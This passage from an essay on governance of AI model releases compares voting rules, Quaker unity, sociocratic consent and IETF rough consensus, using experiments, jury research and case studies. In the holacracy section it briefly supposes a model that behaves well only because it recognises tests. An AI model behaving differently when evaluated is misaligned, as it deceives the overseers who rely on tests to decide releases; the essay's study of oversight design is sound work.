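These figures come from the last 25 rounds, when the students had some practice. With ordinary evidence, groups erred about three times as often under unanimity as under the other two rules. A group that chose red every time would have been wrong in half the rounds, so an error rate of 38 percent is poor. Most of the errors were the equivalent of wrongful holds. When a group saw five blue balls and four red, which made blue the better choice, it chose blue under unanimity only about 4 percent of the time.

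Majority rule did badly in the second setting because it counted a decisive warning as one vote among nine. Majority with veto did well in both settings. Its error rate in the second was slightly higher than unanimity's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A separate veto helps because it lets members express mild doubt without blocking the decision. Under unanimity, a student with a red ball had to either hide the evidence by voting blue or overrule eight other people by voting red. When the evidence was ordinary, 31 percent of students always voted red and 41 percent always voted blue. With a separate veto available, nearly 95 percent of those who saw a red ball cast an ordinary vote for red, and 2 percent vetoed. When a red ball was decisive, 84 percent vetoed.

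A company could copy this rule by having members of a release panel vote yes, no or veto, and releasing the model only if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes. If all five members were unconvinced but none had a specific objection, majority with veto would hold the model, while consent would release it.

The wording on the ballot matters a surprising amount. Bouton and colleagues also tested a mathematically identical version of the rule in which students chose between "blue", "abstain" and "red", with "red" acting as the veto. With ordinary evidence, the new labels raised the error rate from 12.7 to 36.3 percent, almost as high as under unanimity. Of the students who saw a red ball, 28 percent now blocked. Many people apparently vote for whatever label matches their opinion, without thinking much about what the vote does. Engineers who join a panel twice a year might make this mistake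 too, though the experimenters concede that experienced diplomats might not.

The students all wanted the right answer, but a panel member might want to stop every release. That member could do so as easily with a veto as under unanimity.

### What discussion changes

Release panels discuss their decisions, and discussion removes much of the difference between the rules. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without free discussion before the vote. Members shared the same interests in some groups and had conflicting interests in others. The three rules produced clearly different outcomes when groups voted without discussion, much as theory predicts. Discussion shrank these differences considerably and led to better decisions under every rule.

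This happened even where theory predicts that the rule should still matter, probably because people shared their evidence more honestly than a purely self-interested player would. That is encouraging for a company whose staff argue about acceptable risk but would not lie to each other about test results.

Discussion in these experiments was free, though. When participants have to pay to send messages, the differences between rules return, because only groups that need unanimity still talk much. Senior staff have limited time in the week of a launch, so a majority panel might skip the discussion that would have made its voting rule unimportant.

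*Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, presents a theoretical model that supports the same conclusion. At each stage, committee members either vote or wait for more information. A simple majority is more vulnerable to impatient members than a supermajority, because fewer people have to want to stop. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Mock juries, in which volunteers hear a staged trial and try to reach a verdict, provide some evidence on whether real groups behave this way.

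### Unanimous and majority juries

In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed states to accept majority verdicts in noncapital criminal cases. According to EBSCO, the Court reasoned that this would save time and money with little or no harm to the quality of deliberation. Later research confirmed the savings but found that deliberation got worse. The Court reversed itself in 2020.

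Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington ran the best-known experiment, described in *Inside the Jury* (1983). They showed a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial to 69 mock juries, each with twelve people called for jury duty in Massachusetts. Some juries needed all twelve votes for a verdict, some ten and some eight. Juries that needed twelve votes deliberated for 138 minutes on average, those that needed ten for 103 minutes, and those that needed eight for 75.

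The verdicts were broadly similar across the three rules. But a few of the majority juries convicted the defendant of first-degree murder, which legal experts considered the wrong verdict, and none of the juries required to be unanimous did. Majority juries also tended to stop soon after they had enough votes, whether or not the remaining jurors were satisfied. Jurors in small minorities took a larger part in the discussion under unanimity.

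The law firm Proskauer distinguishes "verdict-driven" juries, which vote first and then argue about the options, from "evidence-driven" juries, which work out what happened before they vote. Juries that don't need unanimity are more often verdict-driven. A launch meeting that opens by asking whether anyone wants to hold the release is probably verdict-driven too.

Results from other mock-jury studies are less consistent. *Jury Decision Making*, by Devine, Clayton and colleagues, reviewed 206 studies of juries. In one, juries required to be unanimous disagreed more, shared more information and were more likely to hang (reach no verdict). Others found that the rule had no effect on verdicts or on deliberation time, and one found more hung juries without a unanimity requirement. The typical mock jury had only 30 minutes, which leaves little time for the slow arguments that unanimity is supposed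 to produce. Overall, there is better evidence that unanimity changes the discussion than that it changes the result.

Unanimity also leads to deadlock less often in court than in the Bonn experiment. EBSCO cites a hung-jury rate of 5.5 percent. Jurors can talk to each other, and they feel a duty to agree.

But people may vote for a decision they privately disagree with. In *A Jury of One*, a study of jurors in real felony trials, more than a third said they would have decided differently if the verdict had been theirs alone. *War and Peace in the Jury Room* (Sundby, 2011), based on interviews with jurors in death-penalty cases, describes how hard majorities work to win over the last holdouts. A 5–0 vote to release a model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that all five people privately thought it was safe.

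Lone dissenters rarely win over a majority. One study in the review by Devine and colleagues found that no jury reversed its initial majority unless at least two jurors dissented at the start. So a safety team with one seat on a release panel may have much less than half the influence of a team with two.

The burden of proof also matters. Jurors arguing for acquittal persuade their colleagues more easily than jurors arguing for conviction, presumably because jurors are legally required to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. A company could give doubters a similar advantage by instructing its panel to release a model only if the evidence shows that it is safe. The opposite instruction, to release the model unless the evidence shows that it is dangerous, would favor the launch team.

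The options available also influence juries. In a 1978 experiment, juries convicted less often when they could choose only between premeditated murder and acquittal than when they could also choose unpremeditated murder. Similarly, a panel that can choose only between a full launch and a hold might hold more often than one that can also release the model only to vetted customers. Whether holding more often is good depends on how safe the restricted release is.

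Early votes may make deadlock more likely. *Why Do Juries Hang* reports that members of hung juries remembered taking their first vote within ten minutes on average, sooner than other jurors did. Hung juries were also less likely to start with a large majority, so harder cases may be part of the explanation. Still, people find it awkward to abandon a position they have announced. Written first judgements avoid this problem if nobody reads them out before the discussion.

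### Facts that only one member knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the experimenters divided the facts so that each member knew only some of the best candidate's strengths, although the group together knew everything. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose the best candidate.

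Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of it. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information, and they talked far more about facts everyone already knew than about facts only some members knew.

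Part of the reason is that more people can bring up a fact that everyone knows. If each of four people has a 30 percent chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact all four know comes up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 percent for a fact only one person knows. People also arrive with a preference based on what they have read, and then mostly mention facts that support it. When someone does bring up a new fact, nobody else in the group can confirm it.

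This is a serious problem for a release panel, because its members specialise. The person who knows that a filter failed in long conversations may be the only one who has read those transcripts. If that person doesn't mention the failure, the others will decide without knowing about it, whatever the voting rule. Even a veto helps only if its holder realises the fact is important, which may depend on information someone else has.

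Requiring consensus doesn't reliably improve group decisions, and an atmosphere of consensus can make them worse. In *Quality of Decision Making and Group Norms* (Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, 2001), groups worked on a hidden profile, a problem they could solve only by pooling information that different members held. Groups that had first done a task encouraging critical thinking made better decisions than those whose first task encouraged agreement. In *The Effects of a Normative Intervention on Group Decision-Making Performance* (Hall and Watson, 1970), groups gave better answers to a survival puzzle when they were told to reach consensus without giving in just to keep the peace, and to treat disagreement as useful. The instructions that go with a consensus rule may therefore matter more than the rule.

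Real disagreement helps more consistently. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt et al., 2006) found that groups whose members initially preferred different job candidates chose the best one more often than groups that agreed from the start. This held even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate, because disagreement made members examine the evidence more thoroughly.

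Companies sometimes try to get the benefit of dissent by assigning someone to argue the other side. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation. But *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. An appointed critic is better than none, but a company would do better to choose panel members who don't already agree.

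It also helps to tell everyone who knows what. In an experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), groups trying to solve a murder mystery discussed more of the clues that only one member had when the experimenters announced at the start which member had extra clues about which suspect. A release panel can do this with little effort by naming one person for each area of risk and asking each for the most worrying result they have seen.

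### From the laboratory to a release panel

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. The Bonn students earned about €13 each, and their careers didn't depend on the result. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but also more defensive. Majorities probably tend to win over dissenters even when the stakes are high, since this also happens in murder trials.

A bigger difference from a release decision is that the experiment had a known right answer. After every round, the Bonn students learned which jar it was and how the group had voted, and this seems to have taught them to use the veto properly. When a red ball was decisive, about 25 percent of the students who saw one cast an ordinary vote for red instead of vetoing in the first half of the experiment, compared with 12 percent in the second half. A release panel may make only a few decisions a year and will often never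 learn whether a hold was necessary, so its members are likely to behave more like the students did in the early rounds. Written guidance on what justifies a veto could partly make up for the lack of practice.

The balls were also unusually good evidence, because every student knew exactly how reliable they were and one student's misleading ball didn't make the next student's more likely to mislead. Panel members who rely on the same faulty test can all be misled at once, so the improvement that Goeree and Yariv found would probably be smaller for them.

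The laboratory groups had no boss present. Honest straw polls are harder to get when the chief executive has announced a launch and will decide next year's promotions than among strangers who will never meet again. Even a judge, who has no power over jurors' careers, can sway them. Devine and colleagues describe an experiment in which juries of rigid, authority-minded people acquitted more often than other juries if the judge reminded them that they could disregard the law, and convicted more often if the judge didn't. A panel that wants honest first opinions should probably collect them before the chief executive arrives.

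None of these experiments included a competitor about to launch a similar product. Mock juries have time limits, but these apply equally to both sides. A rival's launch date gives only the people who want to release a reason to hurry. They may press the doubters to give way, and jury research suggests that a lone doubter often would.

The error rates from these experiments therefore shouldn't be applied to release decisions. The case for letting members say no without vetoing seems more likely to hold, because specialists will have both mild doubts and decisive warnings, and a rule with only two options treats them alike. The hidden-profile problem is likely to be at least as bad in a company as in the experiments, since a company's technical evidence is harder to follow than a list of a candidate's strengths. A company could test this by rehearsing a decision on an old model, giving one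 reviewer the only report of a serious flaw, and checking whether the rest of the panel hears about it.

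## Quaker decisions without voting

Most of those experimental groups broke up within a few hours, but Quakers, a religious movement that began in seventeenth-century England, have made decisions together without voting for more than 300 years. Cheng (2019) estimated in *A Cognitive Science Analysis of the Quaker Business Method* that British Quakers hold about 7,000 local and area business meetings a year. These meetings deal with budgets, buildings and sometimes political questions on which members strongly disagree. Sociocracy's consent rule comes partly from Quaker practice.

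### How a meeting reaches a decision

*General counsel on church affairs*, a chapter in Britain Yearly Meeting's handbook *Quaker Faith and Practice*, describes a Quaker business meeting as a form of worship in which members try to discern what God wants the group to do. They don't vote, because they think voting would emphasise their divisions.

The meeting starts in silence. A clerk prepares the agenda, runs the meeting and writes the record. The clerk introduces each item with the relevant facts, then members speak one at a time, to the whole room and not to each other, with a pause after each contribution. Members should arrive well informed but undecided, and shouldn't repeat themselves or try to score debating points.

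When the clerk thinks the group is converging, he or she drafts a minute, a short statement of the decision, and reads it aloud. The clerk tries to capture the "sense of the meeting", the course that the group as a whole now thinks right. If the clerk has misjudged it, members say so and the discussion continues. The minute becomes final only when the members accept it. If they can't agree, the matter usually waits until a later meeting.

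*Beyond Majority Rule* (Sheeran, 1983) describes how Quakers make decisions without voting. Michael Sheeran, a Jesuit priest, spent two years observing and interviewing Quakers around Philadelphia for a doctorate in politics. One of his examples, taken from the Quaker writer Elton Trueblood, concerns a full burial ground. Some members wanted to enlarge it because they thought it unfair that many families would otherwise have no burial space. Others wanted to protect the school playground next to it. The clerk recorded no decision on the first evening, and the meeting took six months to settle the question. By then tempers had cooled, and members agreed on a small extension that served existing members and spared the playground.

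A vote on the first evening would have been faster, but one side would have lost. Waiting also did little harm in this case, since the burial ground stayed as it was.

### Grades of dissent

A Quaker who disagrees with a proposal has several ways to respond.

| What the member does | What usually happens |
| --- | --- |
| Speaks against the proposal | Others respond, and the clerk may change or withdraw the minute |
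| Stands aside: disagrees but doesn't wish to stop the group | The decision goes ahead |
| Asks the clerk to record their opposition in the minute | The decision goes ahead, more hesitantly |
| Stands in the way: cannot accept the proposal | The meeting waits, and members talk to the objector |

Standing aside was the most common form of dissent that Sheeran saw. It let members express doubt without blocking the decision, as students with a separate veto could in the Bonn experiment. Recorded opposition was rare. Five board members had theirs recorded at Pendle Hill, a Quaker study centre, when the board declined to approve of unmarried couples living together but let the administration make exceptions. None of the five tried to block the decision. According to the board's account, which Sheeran quotes, the policy drew less criticism than one might have expected, perhaps because the doubts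 were so visible. Cheng notes that British Quakers seem to use this option less.

Even standing in the way isn't quite a veto. A meeting will wait longer if the objection involves an important principle, if several people share it, or if members respect the objector's judgement. It will wait less if the matter is urgent, and it may go ahead if members consider the objection frivolous. Burton and Bainbridge (2019) conclude in *Spiritual Discernment, the Incorporated Organization, and Corporate Law* that the clerk may ultimately disregard an attempt to block.

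The Quaker method is closer to a weighted vote, with the clerk estimating the weights, than to unanimity or majority rule. A decision can pass while some members still think it is wrong, but fifteen objectors in a room of a hundred can hold one up. The mathematics of committee error supports giving more weight to more accurate members, but Quakers weigh reputation, which may be a poor guide to accuracy on a new subject.

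Standing aside also helps the losing side accept the result. In 1975 a small congregation objected to the budget of Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the regional body, saying it would force the congregation to dismiss its only employee. The clerk declared the budget approved and postponed the question of how to share its cost. Someone called out that he couldn't see how the meeting had approved it when several members did not. The objectors later told Sheeran that they had never wanted to block the budget, only to register their concern. The clerk had declared it approved before they could withdraw their objection themselves, and people still had strong feelings about it months later.

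### The clerk's power

Clerks should keep their own views to themselves, and Britain Yearly Meeting advises them to let someone else take over when they are deeply involved in a decision. But a clerk still chooses the order of business, frames the options, and decides when to offer a minute (the written record of the decision) and how to word it. A clerk who favours a proposal can announce agreement after a few supportive speeches. Opponents who stayed silent may then each assume that nobody else has doubts.

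Members' trust makes this easier. A woman leaving one meeting told Sheeran that she had understood the sense of the meeting completely differently until the clerk stated it. Sheeran had as well, and he wondered how many others had dropped their own interpretation.

Sheeran found some abuses by clerks. A clerk who called on Philadelphia businessmen far more often than on farmers helped cause a schism in 1827. More recently, another repeatedly ignored a member he disliked. But Sheeran thought such behaviour was surprisingly rare, partly because meetings choose clerks for their record of fairness. Much of his evidence for this came from the clerks themselves, although he also watched them at work.

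Other respected members can have as much influence as the clerk. In 1970 a committee proposed that Philadelphia Quakers examine their possessions and practices for racism. The proposal divided the regional meeting, and a month later the clerk still saw no agreement. Then a member known for his judgement, who had said nothing the previous month, said he had kept the document by his bed, read it many times and found nothing in it that conflicted with Quaker tradition. Opponents began discussing how to prevent misunderstandings, and the meeting approved the proposal.

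This may have been good leadership, but Sheeran also considered it a danger that the method has little defence against, because a trusted person can present a personal preference as the group's emerging view. On a release panel, an admired chief scientist could do the same by saying that she had read the whole safety report and felt comfortable.

Specialists can also gain control less admirably, by being the only people who understand their work. One treasurer kept his meeting's accounts so complicated that only he understood them, so no one could challenge his recommendations. An AI company's evaluation team could end up in the same position without intending to.

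### How good is the evidence?

Sheeran interviewed about 150 people and visited about ten of the region's 99 local meetings, some of them only once. This was enough to show how Quakers make decisions. However, he had no comparison group that voted on the same questions, so his study can't establish whether the Quaker method leads to better decisions.

He describes how, in 1948, the United Nations asked the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief organisation, to feed and house refugees in Gaza. Every board member who spoke thought the work was needed but too big for the committee. The chairman called for silence, and ten or fifteen minutes later the board agreed unanimously to accept. The silence may have let members admit what they really believed, or it may have let a strong feeling override sound practical objections, since nobody had produced new evidence. If a release panel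 moved from calling a model too risky to readily approving it in this way, its board should probably ask why.

Cheng divided the Quaker method into 33 "tools", such as pauses and minutes written during the meeting, and compared them with research on memory, bias, problem-solving and social pressure. He found more likely benefits than likely harms. Silence, for example, slows hasty judgements and gives people time to think of other options, though they may also forget what someone said earlier. But he warned that people who value unity too highly can use it as an excuse not to question established views, and that a vague minute can hide a failure to agree. Cheng was predicting how the tools should work and did not measure the decisions they produce.

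Research on companies is also mostly conceptual. *Can We Take the Religion out of Religious Decision-Making?* (Muers and Burton, 2019) explores the philosophical problems of using the method among people who don't share its theology. Burton and Bainbridge argue that British private companies could adopt much of the method but should consider writing special provisions into their articles of association or a shareholder agreement.

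The political scientist Jane Mansbridge provided better evidence on secular groups in *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980), a study of a Vermont town meeting and a crisis centre whose staff of about forty decided by consensus. She concluded that consensus works well when members have largely the same interests. Some of the centre's staff had more influence than others, but this mattered less because they mostly wanted the same things. She argued that when interests conflict, consensus can conceal the conflict, and the weaker side needs the protection of a vote. In the Vermont town, some residents kept quiet at the meeting or stayed away because they feared open conflict or ridicule.

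### Eighty-eight years on slavery

The longest test of the method in Philadelphia concerned slavery. In a protest signed in 1688, four Quakers in nearby Germantown asked fellow members how they would like to be enslaved themselves. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and sent it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it to the Yearly Meeting. The Yearly Meeting declined to judge it because the question affected so many other places. Nobody had to defend slavery, because members could go on owning people as long as the meeting did nothing.

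In 1696 the Yearly Meeting advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves, but it set no penalty. Quakers in Chester pressed for a stronger position during the 1710s, but again got only advice. The historian Jean Soderlund found in *Quakers and Slavery* (1985) that many of the Yearly Meeting's early leaders were slaveholders. Members who protested more forcefully had little success. In 1738 Benjamin Lay plunged a sword into a hollowed-out book filled with red juice to show the Yearly Meeting the bloodshed he believed slavery involved. Quakers expelled him from membership.

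By the 1750s a new generation of leaders had fewer ties to slaveholding. Sheeran's interviewees joked that stubborn disagreements would need "a good Quaker funeral or two", which seems to apply here. Persuasion also mattered. John Woolman, a tailor from New Jersey, visited slaveholders at home, and the teacher Anthony Benezet wrote against the slave trade. In 1754 the Yearly Meeting published a letter that criticised both buying and keeping slaves.

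In the decisive debate, in 1758, some members wanted to wait until God showed a way forward. Woolman answered that delaying out of regard for some people's private interests was a failure of duty. The meeting agreed to bar members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and sent Woolman and others to persuade slaveholders to free the people they held. In 1774 it tightened the rules on buying and selling, and in 1776 it told local meetings to disown members who would not free their slaves.

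The meeting took 70 years to agree on the first real penalty and 88 to prohibit slaveholding. The delay harmed enslaved people, who had no say in the meeting. An early majority vote might not have helped them, since so many influential members owned slaves, but by the 1750s a majority might have acted sooner.

The Quakers' slow process gave them a rule that lasted. By the early 1780s few members in the region still held slaves. American Methodists adopted a rule against slaveholding much more quickly, in 1784, but suspended it within a year after it met opposition. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Methodists had many more members in the South. The Quakers' record also looks better because they expelled those who refused, and because Pennsylvania passed its own gradual abolition law in 1780. Still, years of home visits probably persuaded some people whom a sudden ban would have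 driven out.

Waiting for unity keeps the default in place, as veto-player theory predicts, so a company using the Quaker method for training decisions would need to pause the run before seeking unity.

### Moving the method into a company

The most obvious thing a company lacks is the Quakers' shared belief. Sheeran found that Quakers who had felt deep worship in their meetings were more willing to reconsider their preferences and felt more bound by the decision. One sceptical Quaker accepted decisions he disliked only in the way he would accept the result of any fair system, including a majority vote.

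People who don't share the Quakers' religious beliefs have also used their method of deciding without a vote. Swarthmore College's faculty ran its meetings this way, though most of its members weren't Quakers. The constitution of Scott Bader, a British chemical company founded by a Quaker, refers to deciding by unity instead of a formal vote. The American Friends Service Committee also used the method, and most of the employees taking part in its decisions weren't Quakers. One Quaker preferred the committee's discussions to those of his own congregation because the staff knew each other and had a common purpose. Those two conditions may therefore matter more than shared religious belief.

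Money is a bigger obstacle. Even at the Service Committee, people told Sheeran that the method failed over budgets, where those who pushed hardest often got their way. Members of a release panel may hold shares whose value depends on the launch. By Mansbridge's reasoning, they could reach consensus easily among themselves while their interests conflict with the public's.

A company board can vote unanimously without having Quaker-style unity. A Quaker who sat on several corporate boards told Sheeran that directors choose a management team and then back it unanimously until enough of them want to replace it. Until then, a director with doubts may vote yes simply to avoid weakening the managers.

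The usual complaint about the method is that it is slow. According to Burton and Bainbridge, Adrian Cadbury, who ran his family's chocolate company, recalled that industrial relations often took a lot of debate, but that the company could then carry out its decisions quickly and with commitment. This defence is stronger for limits on who may use a model than for publishing its weights. Many employees must apply the limits carefully, so their commitment is worth waiting for. Publishing weights takes only a few people, and the commitment of everyone else does little to make it safer.

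Quakers can also act quickly. Britain Yearly Meeting authorises a senior official, in consultation with the appropriate clerks or trustees, to issue urgent public statements that follow an established position. A company could seek unity on its safety standards in advance and let one officer block the release of a model that breaches them.

Time limits create a different problem. Munro (2015), in *Discernment and making decisions*, complained that some Quakers are more articulate and confident than others, and some talk too much, so others may leave unheard. Sheeran often saw experienced members counter this by taking up a shy speaker's point and thanking the speaker afterwards. He also saw that pressure on a lone objector grows with each postponement and each visit from a respected member. These visits often reveal a fixable problem in the proposal, as defenders say, but an objector who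 eventually gives way may simply be tired.

Britain Yearly Meeting suggests that when meetings fail, the fault may well lie with ill-prepared members rather than the method. This may be right, but it makes the method hard to test. A company has to choose a rule for the people it employs, including those who come to meetings with their minds made up.

Some parts of the method would work without the religion. Gardner (2010), in *What Wikimedia can learn from the Quakers*, thought that Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, could borrow the Quakers' clearly defined levels of dissent, and a release panel could too. A chair with no stake in the launch would write out the decision, including any conditions, and read it aloud. Each member would then agree, stand aside, record their opposition or block the release with a stated reason. The chief executive or board would receive these responses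 with the decision, so they would see any disagreement on the panel.

After members of Pendle Hill's board had apparently agreed on a new director, the chair asked all sixty of them in turn whether they approved. Several later told Sheeran that this made them feel especially obliged to help the director succeed. In a company, a spoken roll call could also pressure junior staff to agree with their seniors, unless the panel had already collected written views.

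A Quaker clerk's freedom to discount an objection would be riskier in an AI company. Quakers give that power to someone they chose and often know well, while a company's chair may owe the job to the executive who wants to release the model. If a company lets anyone override a blocking objection, it should name that person in advance, require written reasons, and delay the release until the board has read them.

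## Sociocratic consent in companies and technical bodies

Kees Boeke, a Dutch Quaker and peace activist, brought Quaker decision-making into a school. By 1945 the school had about 400 pupils, teachers and other staff, and nobody acted on a proposal until everyone had consented to it, according to Sociocracy.info's *First Implementation of Sociocracy*. Boeke wanted a whole society to work this way. When the Germans arrested him during the war for hiding Jews, he had an early draft of the essay that became *Sociocracy* (1945), a plan for democracy without majority rule, in his pocket.

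One of Boeke's pupils, Gerard Endenburg, took over his family's electrical engineering firm at the end of the 1960s. According to Sociocracy.info's *Gerard Endenburg*, he cut its staff from 160 to 100 in 1970 to turn it into a laboratory for the method. *Governing for the Common Good* (King and Griffin, 2024) explains that he also relaxed Boeke's rule by requiring the absence of objections instead of full agreement, and dates the first full implementation to 1984.

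Consent never covered everything the firm did. *Making organizational learning work* (Romme, 1996) describes circles, small groups of people who work together, setting policy and managers carrying it out. Holacracy, a related system that the technology entrepreneur Brian Robertson introduced in 2008, separates the two more strictly. Its constitution lets a circle use consent only to change its roles and policies and to hold elections. A company that followed it would probably write its release policy by consent and leave each release to one person. Deciding the release itself by consent goes beyond the method's usual purpose.

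### The rounds

Sociocracy and holacracy use much the same steps. Holacracy's *Governance Meeting Card* (2024) gives facilitators the wording for most of them.

1. **Proposal.** A member describes a problem and proposes a way to deal with it.
2. **Clarifying round.** The others ask questions to understand the proposal, but may not argue. The proposer can answer "not specified".
3. **Reaction round.** Everyone except the proposer comments in turn, and nobody replies.
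4. **Amendment.** The proposer may change the proposal in response, but doesn't have to.
5. **Objection round.** The facilitator asks each person, including the proposer, whether adopting the proposal would cause harm. If nobody objects, it passes.
6. **Integration.** The group takes the objections one at a time and looks for a change that removes the objection and still solves the proposer's problem. It then repeats the objection round.
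7. **Review.** Sociocratic circles record how they will measure the decision's success, and check the results on a fixed date.

Turn-taking gives quiet members a chance to speak, but some don't use it. A resident of a co-housing community that King and Griffin studied thought some of her neighbours couldn't gather their thoughts quickly enough and remembered their points the next day. A release panel could reduce this problem by sending members the proposal and test results several days before the meeting.

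A review date makes an imperfect decision easier to accept. Sociocrats ask whether a proposal is "good enough for now, safe enough to try", and a doubtful member may accept a month's trial of something they would never accept permanently. That suits a hosted model with a few hundred customers, but not published weights, which can't be recalled.

Even for a hosted model, if the release stays in force after the review date until the group consents to change it, the launch team can keep the model available by objecting to its withdrawal. If permission instead expires on that date, the team needs everyone's consent again.

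### Which objections count

In Holacracy, an objector must give a reasonable argument that the concern meets all four tests for an objection. An objection that the proposal would break the constitution always counts. The tests were written with job descriptions and company policies in mind, and each could exclude a real concern about an AI model.

| The objector must argue that | How a real safety concern could fail |
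| --- | --- |
| The proposal would make the circle less able to fulfil its purpose or duties | The circle's purpose is to ship products, and the harm would fall on the public |
| It would limit the objector's own role | An engineer from another team found the flaw |
| The proposal would create the problem | A rival has already released a similarly dangerous model |
| The harm is certain, or could become significant before the circle could adapt | The company expects to be able to switch the model off in time |

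The fourth test is the most useful for release decisions because it excludes speculative worries only when the group could easily fix the problem. An objection to publishing weights would pass easily, while the same objection to a small hosted trial might not.

Under the Holacracy constitution, the facilitator may judge only whether the objector has offered a logical argument for each test, not whether the argument is accurate or important. Holacracy's *Facilitator Basics* goes further and lets only the objector decide whether the objection meets the tests. A member with a false but logical argument can therefore block a proposal, at least temporarily.

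The objector must also try in good faith to find an amendment that would solve the proposer's problem, and the facilitator must drop the objection if the objector doesn't. This is sensible for office rules. But a reviewer who suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests may have no amendment to offer, and a facilitator in a hurry could mistake that for bad faith.

### Two links between circles, and what happens when consent fails

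Two people link each circle to the circle above it. The higher circle usually chooses one, the circle's leader, and the circle's own members elect the other, a delegate. At Ternary, a firm that used sociocracy, the leader and the delegate took part in both circles' decisions, according to strategy+business. Ternary's top circle also had separate members to represent workers, investors, the industry and the firm's social purpose.

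For an AI company, the second link may be more valuable than the consent rule. An evaluation team could elect a delegate to the release panel, and the executive running the launch couldn't replace that delegate with someone more agreeable. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group.

Double linking takes a lot of time, though. Some circles in King and Griffin's community didn't do it, partly because it meant more meetings.

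The same community had trouble when consent failed. One resident recalled that the group didn't know what to do when somebody had an objection nobody else agreed with. Disputes over parking a large van and changing the look of a house became so bitter that people threatened to leave.

In Holacracy, the facilitator can declare a "process breakdown" if members have spent a reasonable amount of time and effort on a proposal without resolving it. The facilitator may then judge the logic and relevance of the arguments, and the facilitator of the circle above may take over. If there is no circle above, the circle's own facilitator gets all these powers. The chair of a release panel at the top of a company could therefore gain power over an objection by declaring that the panel had failed to resolve it.

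Silence usually counts as consent. *Highly Egalitarian Organizations* (Minnaar, 2023) notes that in Endenburg's system, people who miss a meeting automatically consent to its decisions. Holacracy has a similar rule, and it lets circles set a time limit for objections. It also lets someone who wants to take an action that would be hard to undo announce it, wait a reasonable time, and go ahead if nobody with authority over the matter objects. Applied to publishing weights, this rule makes release the default.

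### What researchers have measured

There is very little evidence that sociocratic consent improves decisions. *Participation in Sociocratic Organizations* (Pölderl, 2023) searched two academic databases, found only 36 relevant articles, and concluded that the method had received little empirical study. King and Griffin describe the evidence for its benefits as largely anecdotal.

Georges Romme, a Dutch management scholar, has long studied sociocratic firms. In *Circular organizing and triple loop learning* (1999), he and Van Witteloostuijn used the sociocratic organisation as a case study of how companies learn and how they change the way they learn. Such a case study can explain how the method works, but showing that consent led to better decisions would require a comparison with similar firms that decided in other ways.

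Romme's most relevant result for a release panel comes from *Unanimity Rule and Organizational Decision Making* (2004), which simulated organisations that needed unanimous decisions under varying pressure to decide. The organisations recovered even from severe shocks when pressure was below a critical level, but close to that level a small change could make decision-making collapse. Large groups were more likely to cross the threshold, so Romme concluded that large organisations need to split such decisions among small units within a hierarchy. The simulation suggests that a panel could handle one launch a quarter but stop reaching decisions when three models arrive in the same month.

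Pölderl, citing a 2018 book by Christian Rüther, reports that two pioneering firms, Endenburg's own company and Reekx, another well-known Dutch example, moved away from the method after a change of chief executive. Keeping the consent rule apparently depends on the chief executive's support, even though the rule gives everyone a veto.

Holacracy has attracted more attention, mostly because of the online shoe retailer Zappos. In March 2015 its chief executive, Tony Hsieh, told staff to accept the system or take a buyout. French (2016) reported that 14 percent left in the first round. Quartz's *Zappos only lost 7% of its managers in its recent employee exodus* put the number at 210 people, including 7 percent of managers and 18 percent of other staff. The lower rate among managers is surprising, since they were the ones losing their positions. Fortune reported that annual staff turnover had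 reached 29 percent by 2016.

These numbers are weak evidence about holacracy. Some people will take a generous buyout whatever the reason for it, and Zappos was also struggling with a big software project and a new business strategy. Nobody knows how many employees would have left otherwise, and departures don't measure the quality of decisions.

A more careful comparison favours holacracy. In *Holacracy, a modern form of organizational governance*, Weirauch, Galliker and Elfering (2023) surveyed 95 employees of holacratic companies in Switzerland and Germany and matched them with similar workers at traditional companies. The holacratic employees scored higher for feeling appreciated at work (5.33 against 4.14) and reported slightly fewer tasks that seemed unnecessary or unreasonable (2.49 against 2.78).

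However, the researchers recruited the holacracy group mainly through LinkedIn. Of 240 people who clicked on the link, 95 completed the survey, and 38 percent of participants were circle leaders. The survey could not reach people who had hated the system and quit. People who are willing to work under consent, and who stay, may well be easier to satisfy than the staff of an AI laboratory that adopted it suddenly. The researchers also asked about working life, not about whether the companies made good decisions.

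For King and Griffin's study, one of the two researchers spent four days in a retirement community of about 40 residents and interviewed 16 of them, deliberately including sceptics. Many residents felt listened to, but founders' opinions carried extra weight, and those who knew the rules best could use them to get what they wanted. The study covers only this community, whose hardest decisions were about buildings and neighbours.

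### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards computers use to communicate, makes decisions more like those of a release panel. Its participants are experts, they disagree about technical risk, and many work for companies with money at stake. It has no formal membership, so it couldn't easily hold a vote.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) uses "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) describes principles of rough consensus but doesn't change the official process. Resnick credits Sheeran's book on the Quakers with inspiring some of his thinking.

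A working group must address every technical objection but doesn't have to accommodate it. Suppose an engineer objects that a design is clumsier than an alternative. The others may agree, but answer that they have already tested the design and that switching would be risky. If the chair finds that the group has seriously considered the objection and has good reasons for its answer, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the engineer still objects. The engineer should also get an explanation.

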